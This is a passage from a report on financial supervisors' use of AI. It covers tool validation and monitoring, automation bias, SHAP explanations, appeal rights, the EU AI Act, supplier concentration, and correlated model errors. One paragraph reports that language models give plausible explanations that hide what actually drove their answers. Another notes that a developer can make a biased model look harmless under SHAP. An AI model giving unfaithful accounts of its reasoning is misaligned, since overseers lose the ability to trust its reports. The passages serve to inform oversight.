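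**Monitoring.** Every six months, staff read 12 or 13 randomly chosen plans in full, again without seeing the tool's output, which should give them about 50 issues. If the tool has missed eight or more, the authority suspends it. The table shows how often that would happen:

| True missed-issue rate | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 4% |
| 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 81% |

The rule rarely suspends a tool that still works as well as before, and it usually catches a severe decline, but it would miss a rise from 8% to 12% in three out of four checks. The authority could lower the threshold, which would cause more unnecessary suspensions, or have staff read more plans, which would use up the time the tool was meant to save. The authority can also pool the results of several checks, as long as the tool hasn't changed between them.

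Suppliers replace their models, sometimes within months, and may switch off the old version. Suppose the new version also misses 16 of the 200 issues, but only six of them are the same. The overall miss rate is unchanged, but supervisors who have learned to read the cash chapter closely are now looking in the wrong place for the other ten. The authority therefore has to repeat the validation for each new version.

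OSFI's letter responding to comments on its draft *Guideline E-23* addresses a similar difficulty with models that keep learning. Banks asked how to get approval for a model that is always changing, and OSFI told them to set their own criteria for a material change. For the recovery-plan tool, a supervisor could treat any new supplier version as a material change, and a small edit to the instructions as material if it changes more than 5% of the findings on the test plans.

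Repeated testing makes the test set less useful. If developers adjust the instructions after each test until the tool passes, the tool may fit those 50 plans better than others. The validators can keep some plans hidden from the developers and add newly read ones from each round of monitoring. The authority can reduce the number of changes to the model by running it on its own computers. Araujo and colleagues note that small language models are suitable for this, although a smaller model may miss more.

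Agents are even harder to test, because an early mistake can affect every later step. If an agent completes each of ten steps correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly only 82% of the time. Araujo and colleagues recommend combining human oversight with systematic testing, validation and monitoring. Validators would want to test the individual steps as well as the final result, to see where the agent goes wrong.

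Suppose the tool misses nine issues out of 50 and the authority suspends it. Supervisors go back to reading plans in full, which is possible only if enough of them still know how. They also have to decide which plans to reread, since the tool may have been getting worse for months. The authority keeps the old outputs because a bank may challenge a decision after the supplier has switched off the version used in making it.

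### What a human reviewer can correct

Most authorities rely on a human decision as the final safeguard. The GAO reported in 2025 that US financial regulators used AI to inform staff decisions, but not as the only basis for them. "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people," said a participant in a survey of ten central banks, according to NDTV.

In the example, a reviewer who reads the tool's 300 alerts can dismiss the false ones but will not see the 16 issues the tool missed. Having a person make the final decision therefore protects banks from false accusations much better than it protects depositors from overlooked problems.

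Reviewers also tend to accept advice that they could have recognised as wrong. Experiments in other fields have measured this:

- In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid responded to 97% of important events. Those with an aid that failed to mention these events responded to 59%, although the instruments showed them correctly.
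- In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right in 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The situation in the flight study resembles that of a supervisor who skims the sections a tool has not flagged. The mammogram study shows that experience helps but isn't enough. Neither study tested bank supervisors, who usually have more time and can ask the bank for its side. But a supervisor may never learn that a recovery plan would have failed, whereas a radiologist may learn within weeks that a diagnosis was wrong.

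People can also trust a model too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make errors often abandoned it, even when it had forecast better than they had. A supervisor who remembers one embarrassing false alert may start dismissing accurate ones.

Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help people judge an AI system's recommendation. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had more success reducing over-reliance with designs that made people think first, such as asking for their own answer before showing the system's. But participants liked these designs least, so supervisors might look for ways around them.

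An authority could use this approach for a sample of cases. The supervisor records a view of the plan before seeing the tool's findings, then notes any change of mind and the reason for it. The authority could also add a few invented alerts to the list, count how many the reviewers accept, and remove them before anyone contacts a bank. Reviewers also need enough time to question the alerts. A reviewer with 300 alerts to check in a 37.5-hour week has seven and a half minutes for each, which is barely enough to find the relevant clause and too little to challenge the tool's reading of it.

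### Explaining a model's output

A supervisor who is meant to question a prediction needs to know what produced it. The most widely used method for explaining the predictions of numerical models is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly.

Suppose that an early-warning model gives a bank a 12% chance of distress, compared with 2% for a typical bank. The bank has little capital and many bad loans. SHAP needs to know what the model would predict with only some of this information:

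| What the model knows | Predicted chance of distress |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 2% |
| Low capital only | 4% |
| Many bad loans only | 5% |
| Both | 12% |

If the capital figure is added to the model first, it raises the estimate by 2 percentage points (from 2% to 4%). If it is added second, after the bad loans, it raises the estimate by 7 points (from 5% to 12%). SHAP takes the average, 4.5 points. The bad loans add 3 or 8 points, depending on the order, for an average of 5.5. The two contributions sum to 10 points, the difference between the estimates for this bank and a typical one.

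With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which the model could learn them. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software uses shortcuts or a sample. In general, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

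The results need careful reading because the contributions can change even when the bank has not. Suppose the developers add a second, nearly identical measure of bad loans, and either one gives the model as much information as both together. The prediction stays at 12%, but capital's contribution rises from 4.5 to 5.3 points and each measure of bad loans contributes 2.3, so capital now looks like the main problem. The contributions also depend on which bank counts as typical and on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as missing.

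SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. A large contribution from low capital doesn't prove that low capital endangers the bank, or that raising it would remove the danger. If the model has learned a false pattern, the SHAP values will reflect it, which can help a validator find the error. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could build a biased model that looks harmless under SHAP. This matters more when a supervisor inspects a bank's model than when it inspects its own.

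The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Noor, whose partners include the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA, develops tools that explain AI models to supervisors. It aims to let supervisors examine banks' models, including their robustness and fairness, without relying on the banks' own explanations. The authorities could use the same tools on their own models. The tools also need testing, which a validator could do by training a model on data with a planted rule, for instance that banks with a certain postcode always fail, and checking whether the explanation reveals it.

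Explanations have also proved useful for checking data. The BIS suggests comparing different methods of explaining why a model marked a record as an outlier. If the explanation for a flagged loan is its interest rate, the lender knows to check that field first.

These methods work less well for language models, whose inputs may be thousands of words. Users often ask the model to explain itself, but its account may not describe how it reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by, for example, reordering the answer options in the prompt's sample questions so that the correct one was always (A). The models, which are now old, chose (A) more often and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

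The supervisor can defend a finding from a document check to the bank, even when nobody can explain the model, if the recovery-plan tool quotes the rule and the plan, as the BIS's bond screening does.

### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

A supervisor's decision can cost a bank millions or end a director's career, so the law usually requires the authority to justify it. A model's score is rarely enough, because the authority needs to show which facts it relied on, which rule applies and how the facts connect to the rule.

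**European Union.** Except in urgent cases, the ECB must hear a bank before deciding against it. It must also state the facts and legal grounds for its decision. The bank has a month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine the decision, and can also challenge it in the EU's courts. The Board's opinion does not bind the ECB.

EU courts enforce supervisors' duty to give reasons for their decisions. In 2018 the ECB fined Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries a total of €4.8 million for breaching capital rules. In 2020 the EU's General Court upheld the finding of breaches but annulled the fines, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it calculated them. The case did not involve AI, but an authority that used a model to set a fine and could not explain the amount would face the same objection.

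A bank may not learn that the ECB used a model in its case. It has a right to see the ECB's file on the case, but not confidential information, which can include internal documents. This may not matter much if the decision is based on a passage in the bank's own recovery plan, because the bank can dispute the passage. It matters more if the ECB used a model to select that bank, and not its competitors, for a costly inspection, since there may be no formal decision to challenge.

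EU data protection law gives individuals, but not companies, an additional protection by restricting decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another party draws strongly on it. The ruling is relevant to supervisors' checks of whether a director is fit for the post. If supervisors almost always follow a tool's rating, a human official's signature may not be enough to keep the process outside the restriction.

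In the United States, courts can set aside an agency's formal decision if it is arbitrary. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* ruling in 1943, they have judged such decisions by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An agency that relied on a model's output therefore can't construct a better justification once somebody sues.

Much bank supervision works through ratings and examiners' findings that seldom reach a court. A 1994 law requires the federal banking agencies to offer an internal appeal against the important ones. The official who hears the appeal must not report to the official who made the finding. But if both use the same AI tool, the second may repeat the first one's error, so the appeal should include a reading of the original documents without the tool.

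**United Kingdom.** An authority that wants to fine a firm or refuse to approve a senior manager generally first sends a warning notice with its reasons and allows at least 14 days for a reply. If it goes ahead, it issues a decision notice, and the recipient normally has 28 days to refer the case to a specialist court, the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal can consider evidence that the authority did not have when it decided. A firm could therefore bring an expert to argue that a surveillance model had wrongly flagged its trades.

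An authority cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier under any of these systems, but winning compensation from the authority can be difficult. In the EU, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of the law. UK law largely protects financial regulators from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights. A bank or director harmed by a faulty model may therefore get the decision overturned without recovering the money they lost, which makes it more important to catch errors before the decision.

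For each decision in which the recovery-plan tool played a part, the authority should keep the plan, a record of the tool's version, its complete output and the reviewer's notes, because running the tool again a year later may produce a different list of findings, even if the supplier still offers the same version.

### Supervisory tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies and public authorities, including EU institutions such as the ECB. It places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it does not include supervising banks.

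The Act's preamble also states that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services or to calculate the capital requirements of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk. Similar wording covers systems that financial intelligence units use to analyse information as an administrative task under money-laundering law. Most of the tools that supervisors use for checking data, searching documents or forecasting distress therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk class.

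Some supervisory uses could still fall within the high-risk class. If national law gives a market regulator the power to investigate crimes, a tool that assesses the reliability of evidence or profiles suspects may count as high-risk law enforcement. A tool that an authority uses to filter its own job applicants is high-risk whatever the authority's other powers. A tool for judging bank directors is harder to classify, because the supervisor evaluates candidates but does not hire them.

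For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, record-keeping, testing and human oversight. It specifically mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of these systems. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties and August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The classification matters more for supervisors than the date, because it leaves most of their tools with no specific legal requirement for testing. Independent validation of those tools depends largely on whether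 the authority chooses to meet the standard it sets for banks.

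## Dependence on the AI suppliers that supervised firms use

An authority can suddenly lose access to an AI model, even one it has validated carefully, if a data centre fails or the supplier changes its terms. The banks it supervises face the same risk, and often depend on the same supplier.

### From the chip to the chatbot

Suppose a supervisor asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a bank's liquidity report. Copilot, the application the user sees, passes the request to a language model, often one of OpenAI's. The model runs in a cloud data centre, on chips that Nvidia probably designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. An analyst at the bank may use a small software firm's application that calls the same model in the same data centre.

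The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) counts training data as a fifth layer and describes chips as the most concentrated. It also warns that large technology companies increasingly work at several layers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and offer models that run well on it. This is convenient for customers but makes it harder for them to switch suppliers.

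Authorities and firms almost always share suppliers at the chip layer. That dependence is slow to cause harm, because chips already installed keep working if deliveries stop. Clouds and models can fail within minutes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who uses which:

| | Authorities | All financial firms | Traditional institutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| OpenAI | 48% | 76% | 64% |
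| Google | 22% | 57% | 47% |
| Microsoft | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 35% | 24% |
| None | 24% | 5% | 9% |
| **Cloud** | | | |
| Microsoft Azure | 39% | 29% | 43% |
| Amazon Web Services | 10% | 46% | 29% |
| Google Cloud | 3% | 24% | 19% |
| None | 46% | 14% | 17% |

Across all respondents, including companies that sell AI, 69% used OpenAI's models. The share among authorities is lower partly because a quarter of them use no models of this kind. Of the 99 authorities that do, 63% use OpenAI's. If an authority that uses OpenAI's models supervises 50 traditional institutions, about 32 of those institutions probably use them too.

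The Cambridge researchers stress that firms favour Amazon's cloud while authorities favour Microsoft's Azure. Fintechs account for most of that difference. Traditional institutions also prefer Azure, so a bank supervisor is more likely to use the same cloud provider as its banks than the overall figures suggest.

These figures include any use, however slight. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which the FSB cites, measured dependence more directly. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of UK financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. Over the same period, the top three model providers rose from 18% to 44% of all the providers that firms named. But firms rated only about 16% of the outsourced uses as highly material, so at least in 2024, most could have lost their AI supplier for a day without serious harm.

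### Measuring one authority's dependence

The FSB proposes indicators for the criticality, concentration and substitutability of AI services. A service is critical if its failure could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Concentration depends on how many services rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers. Substitutability depends on the time and cost of switching and how many good alternatives exist.

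The FSB wrote these indicators for firms, but an authority can apply them to itself. It has no profits to protect, so the test of criticality becomes whether it could still meet its legal duties and act on a failing bank. This invented authority supervises 40 banks with six tools:

| Tool | Critical? | Model | Runs on | Time to replace supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error checks on reported data | Yes | Its own isolation forest | Its own servers | – |
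| Reading daily liquidity reports in a crisis | Yes | Supplier A | Cloud X | 6 months |
| Screening recovery plans | No | Supplier A | Cloud X | 4 months |
| Searching past findings | No | Its own small network | Cloud X | 2 months |
| Answering questions about rules | No | Supplier A | Cloud X | 1 month |
| Drafting and translation | No | Supplier B | Cloud X | 1 week |

Supplier A provides the model for three of the six tools, and cloud X runs five. A register that listed only model suppliers would show two companies, A and B, and B would look like a possible substitute for A, even though both would stop if cloud X failed.

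An authority can assess a supplier's substitutability by comparing the time it needs to replace the supplier with the time it can wait. Recovery plans arrive once a year, so taking four months to replace the supplier is tolerable. Liquidity reports in a crisis can't wait a day, so supervisors have to be the fallback and read the reports themselves. If each report takes an hour and a half to read, 40 reports take 60 hours, or a day's work for eight supervisors, and the authority needs to know which eight would do it.

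Slow switching also makes it easier for the supplier to raise its prices. Suppose the authority runs each of its 40 recovery plans through the model five times, at 150,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run. At $10 per million tokens, the 30 million tokens cost $300. Even if the price rose tenfold, paying $3,000 would be cheaper than spending weeks of staff time validating a replacement.

The FSB also suggests measuring the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations depend on outside AI services. Suppose 25 of the 40 banks, with 70% of all assets, also run critical operations on cloud X. An outage at cloud X could start a liquidity crisis and simultaneously disable the authority's second tool, which is meant to monitor such a crisis. The authority would miss this risk if separate departments assessed its suppliers and the banks' suppliers.

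### A shared outage

Suppose each cloud is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If a bank and its supervisor share a cloud, both are down together for all nine hours, compared with about 32 seconds a year if they use different clouds that fail independently.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia disrupted services around the world. In Britain it affected Lloyds Bank, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and the website of the tax authority, HMRC. The fault was in ordinary cloud services, but AI tools that run on a cloud also stop working when that cloud fails. Some evidence also suggests that investors already depend on language models. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices.

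Leaving the cloud might make an authority's tools less reliable, since large providers have more engineers and spare capacity than a supervisor does. But the timing of outages matters to a supervisor as much as their total length. Twenty hours of outages a year on its own servers, spread over quiet days, could do less harm than nine hours of cloud outages that always coincide with trouble at the banks.

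### Changed and withdrawn models

An AI model can quickly become unavailable to customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disabled some access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a US export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). By 1 July it was restoring Fable 5 with additional safeguards. If a request triggers the security controls, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead, as Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*.

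A fallback like this could be awkward for a supervisor that uses AI to look for gaps in banks' cyber defences, because its requests resemble an attacker's and may trigger the controls more often than most. The supervisor would have validated Fable 5 but would sometimes get answers from Opus 4.8. It can guard against this by testing both models and, if the supplier discloses which one produced each answer, logging that.

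A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it retires a model, and perhaps to keep the old and new versions running together for a period. Such terms are unlikely to help when a government orders the change, so the authority also needs either a second model that it has already tested or staff who can do the work themselves.

### Confidential data on a supplier's servers

A supervisor's questions can be as sensitive as its documents. An official might ask a chatbot how to protect depositors if a named bank fails this weekend, and that question alone could start a run if it leaked. Encryption protects the text on its way to the supplier and in storage, but the model normally has to process it unencrypted.

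Business contracts commonly bar the supplier from training on customers' data and limit how long it keeps them, but courts can override such limits. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise version or customers whose contracts ruled out storage altogether. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows US authorities with a valid legal order to demand data that an American company controls, even on servers abroad. The ECB would therefore still face this risk if it used a data centre in Frankfurt run by an American company.

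Large public bodies can struggle to control these contracts. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect through its office software, and for what purposes. The Commission did not satisfy the supervisor until July 2025.

A leak would also damage supervision. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and some large banks reportedly stopped sending the agency certain data electronically. The breach didn't involve an AI tool, but a store of every question supervisors had asked about every bank would attract intruders more than most staff mailboxes do.

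### Judging a company the authority relies on

Suppose the invented authority discovers that the supplier of cloud X has hidden a serious security fault. It would normally press banks to move their critical operations elsewhere, perhaps within three months. But the authority needs six months to move its own liquidity tool off cloud X. This gives it a reason to allow banks more time or to accept the supplier's assurances, and outsiders could not tell whether it had made that decision on the merits.

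Less obvious pressures add to the conflict of interest. The supplier's engineers may have helped build the authority's tools, and the authority's staff may know that supplier's products much better than any rival's. An authority can reduce the conflict by separating the staff who buy technology from those who assess suppliers, and by publishing what it buys and from whom. It could also ask another authority to lead the assessment, although that authority may well use the same cloud provider.

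### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to about forty organisations, most of them American, because the model is good at finding software flaws, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reports that the first group included only one bank, but that several US banks had the model within weeks. Anthropic planned to include European and British banks soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026).

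Access to Anthropic's Mythos model took much longer than "soon" suggested. In mid-May large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while euro area banks still had no access, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model with British banks but the process with the US administration seemed to be holding it up. In mid-July the few banks in Britain with access were mainly arms of US lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. By then Anthropic had started to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States.

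Financial supervisors seem to have had less access than the largest banks:

- **United States.** The Federal Reserve and the Treasury called bank chiefs to an extraordinary meeting in April to warn them about Mythos. The Fed itself then lacked access for at least three months, and in late July it was unclear whether it had gained any, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).
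- **Euro area.** The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to make an official request for the technology. ECB supervisors questioned banks about their preparations, and on 7 July the ECB told them to submit plans against AI-assisted attacks by 31 October, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.
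- **International.** Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the FSB, which Bailey chairs, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). In a briefing, though, the supplier chooses what to show.

Suppose a bank says it used Mythos to find 60 flaws and has fixed them all. A supervisor without access to the model can check the 60 repairs, but can't easily tell whether the bank searched all its systems or left out some of the findings. The supervisor could ask for the model's complete output, or have outside testers with access repeat part of the search.

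There was a good reason to restrict Mythos, since attackers could use the same abilities and every additional user makes a leak more likely. That reason applies less to a handful of supervisors working under secure conditions than to hundreds of banks. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president, also objected to the restriction on competition grounds, saying that all relevant institutions should have access.

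Access to a supplier's models can also lapse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but does not supervise banks, took part in pre-release testing of Anthropic's earlier models. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left it out of the testing for Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

Mythos is an extreme case, and most supervisory tools do not need a model like it. But the June directive also affected Fable 5, so authorities outside the United States cannot assume that political limits will apply only to specialised cyber models.

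### What authorities don't know about firms' suppliers

The authority in the invented example had to know which banks used cloud X, and for what, to find the overlap. Few authorities have that information for AI. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 24% of authorities collected data on firms' use of AI and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Only 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

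The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and found that a large majority collected data on AI adoption. This is compatible with the Cambridge result. The FSB's 28 responses came mostly from supervisors in large economies, and many respondents counted voluntary one-off surveys as data collection. The Cambridge sample includes many small authorities in developing countries.

Even the better-informed authorities know little about what would happen if a supplier failed. The FSB found that few assess how critical an AI service is, and those that do tend to rely on the firms' own judgements. It saw little evidence that anyone examines in depth how easily a service could be replaced. The surveys rarely include AI suppliers, and a bank may not know which model is inside the software it buys, or which cloud that model runs on.

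An authority could start by asking firms which model each critical use of AI relies on, which cloud runs it, how long the firm could do without it, and when the firm last tested the fallback. For 40 banks with five critical uses each, the answers would fill 200 rows of a spreadsheet. The authority can add its own AI tools to the same spreadsheet.

### Running models in-house

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. An authority that runs one on its own servers keeps its data there and decides when to change versions. The supplier can stop releasing new models, but it can't switch off a copy the authority already has.

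In the Cambridge survey, 17% of authorities used models from Meta, whose Llama models can be downloaded, and 9% used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of these authorities may have used the models through an outside service. The two models that the Bundesbank tested on prospectuses were also openly available.

The main costs are hardware and skilled staff. One of those models, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus room for the text being processed. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one chip, but can make the model less accurate. The authority also needs engineers to keep the system secure and a spare machine in case the first fails. The FSB points out that small language models need much less computing power.

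A model that supervisors run in-house also has to perform well enough for their work. According to the FSB, closed models were still more widely used in 2025 and generally performed better, although six of the 25 highest-ranked models on one public leaderboard that July had open licences. Supervisors could not have run Mythos in-house, because Anthropic did not publish its weights.

### Several suppliers or a shared platform

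A second supplier helps only if its model runs on a different cloud and the authority has already tested it. Each extra model requires another validation and another contract, and the FSB warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. The backup may also slow down when the first supplier fails, because that supplier's other customers will be switching too. A reasonable compromise is to keep a tested second model only for critical tools, such as one of the six in the invented example.

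Authorities can also share the cost of a platform. If a secure system for running models costs €12 million a year, few small authorities can afford one, but 20 could pay €600,000 each. The ECB's Athena already works partly this way, because supervisors at national authorities use it too. Joint buyers can also demand better contract terms than a small authority could get alone.

A shared platform creates a new common point of failure, requires its members to agree on who may see whose data, and takes time to build. Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank who advises the UK government on AI in finance, told Seers that Britain needs its own AI infrastructure and models and does not have two years to wait. Rees also suggested building relationships with AI companies in other countries, such as France and China. That would spread the political risk, though an authority would have to consider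 whether to trust any of them with confidential data.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Supervisors have traditionally controlled suppliers through the banks, which remain responsible for what they outsource. This works poorly when the supplier is much larger than the bank and offers everyone the same contract. The EU and the UK have therefore given authorities direct powers over the most important suppliers.

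**European Union.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory agencies designated 19 critical suppliers under it, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. For each supplier, one of the agencies leads the oversight and can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations.

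If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection, the agency can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue, for at most six months. For a supplier with yearly revenue of €73 billion, the maximum is €2 million a day and about €365 million over six months, or half a percent of a year's revenue. The agency can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. National authorities can, as a last resort, require firms to stop using the service, but that might hurt the firms more than the supplier.

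In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate the first suppliers, four US cloud providers, until July 2026. According to Seers, Rohit Dhawan, another government adviser and the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested adding AI companies. Banks have an interest in this because it would put more of the burden on their suppliers. It would still fill a gap, because an authority that oversees a cloud provider has little say over when a separate company changes the model that runs there.

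Neither regime would have secured early access to Mythos. DORA sets rules for managing technology risk but gives supervisors no right to use a supplier's product, as ActuIA points out. Both regimes also focus on services to financial firms, so an authority has to negotiate its own contract terms if it wants notice of model changes, continued access to old versions or limits on data storage for the tools it uses.

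## Shared errors and herding when supervisors and firms use similar models

One danger of a model monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same or very similar models, is shared error. If a bank's model and its supervisor's model make the same mistake, nobody may notice for years, because each seems to confirm the other. Another danger is herding, in which many firms make the same trades at the same time. Discussions of AI in finance often conflate the two, but they differ in their evidence and remedies, and shared errors cause institutions to overlook a risk rather than act on it simultaneously.

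### When both checks miss the same problem

Suppose a bank uses a language model to find gaps in its recovery plan before submitting it, and the supervisor uses another to find the gaps that remain. Each model misses 10% of gaps. If the misses are unrelated, both models miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the models tend to miss the same gaps, the share is larger:

joint miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of gaps that each model misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the models always miss the same gaps. With p = 10%:

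| Correlation (r) | Gaps that both models miss | Chance that the supervisor's model misses a gap the bank's model missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 78% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

The last column matters most to the supervisor, because the bank has already fixed the gaps its own model found. Validators who test the supervisor's tool on plans written before the bank used AI may correctly find that it misses 10% of gaps. If r is 0.5, the same tool would miss 55% of the gaps that remain in the plans the bank now submits.

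A correlated second check is still better than none. Even if the two models' errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1), together they miss no more than one would alone. The harm comes from treating the second check as independent, for example by cutting inspections because a plan has passed both checks.

The formula also assumes that the bank wants to find its gaps. If the bank knows about a gap and hides it, only the supervisor's miss rate matters.

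### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

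The r in the formula depends on how often both models are wrong. The 60% and 42% figures don't measure this, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. How often two models fail together and whether they make the same mistake both matter to a supervisor. Comparing their answers reveals a problem if they misread a rule differently, but is falsely reassuring if they misread it in the same way.

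Legal questions are closer to a supervisor's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Estimates of r itself come from forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the right-or-wrong results of agents running on the same model, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. At 0.68, two checks that each miss 10% would jointly miss 7.1%. The value of asking many such agents is also limited:

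effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.68, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of different models. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the paper's figure of 1.3. But the correlation is between the sizes of errors in probability forecasts, which depend partly on luck. If 30% is a sensible estimate for an event and the event happens, every model and careful human forecaster that gave that estimate will be off by 70 percentage points.

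Some problems are also hard for everyone. Suppose 90 of 100 gaps are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other ten are hard and each checker misses 82%. Each checker then misses 10% of all gaps. Two checkers working separately would still both miss about 6.8% of gaps, which corresponds to an r of 0.64.

The remedy for joint misses depends on why the errors are correlated, which the joint-miss rate does not show. Using a different model may help if similar training caused the shared mistake, but it will help much less if the bank has buried the gap in a badly written annex.

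Separating these causes is difficult. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the measured correlation between models' errors depends on which models are compared. When the comparison included only similar models, the correlation could not be distinguished from noise, because the analysis treated the questions they all got wrong as hard questions. The correlation became visible when the comparison included more varied models, some of which could answer those questions. An authority that compares two models from one supplier could therefore wrongly conclude that their errors are unrelated.

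Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But better models also make fewer mistakes. If each model's miss rate, p, falls from 10% to 2% while the correlation between their misses, r, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the joint-miss rate still falls, from 5.5% to 1.6%. The remaining misses may be more dangerous if everyone has come to trust the models.

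Similar models can also raise the same false alerts. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If their rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any good ranking would reject. Still, an innocent customer flagged by one bank's model could also be flagged at other banks, and a supervisor who reviews the customer's complaint with a similar model may miss the error.

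### A bank's draft and a supervisor's reader

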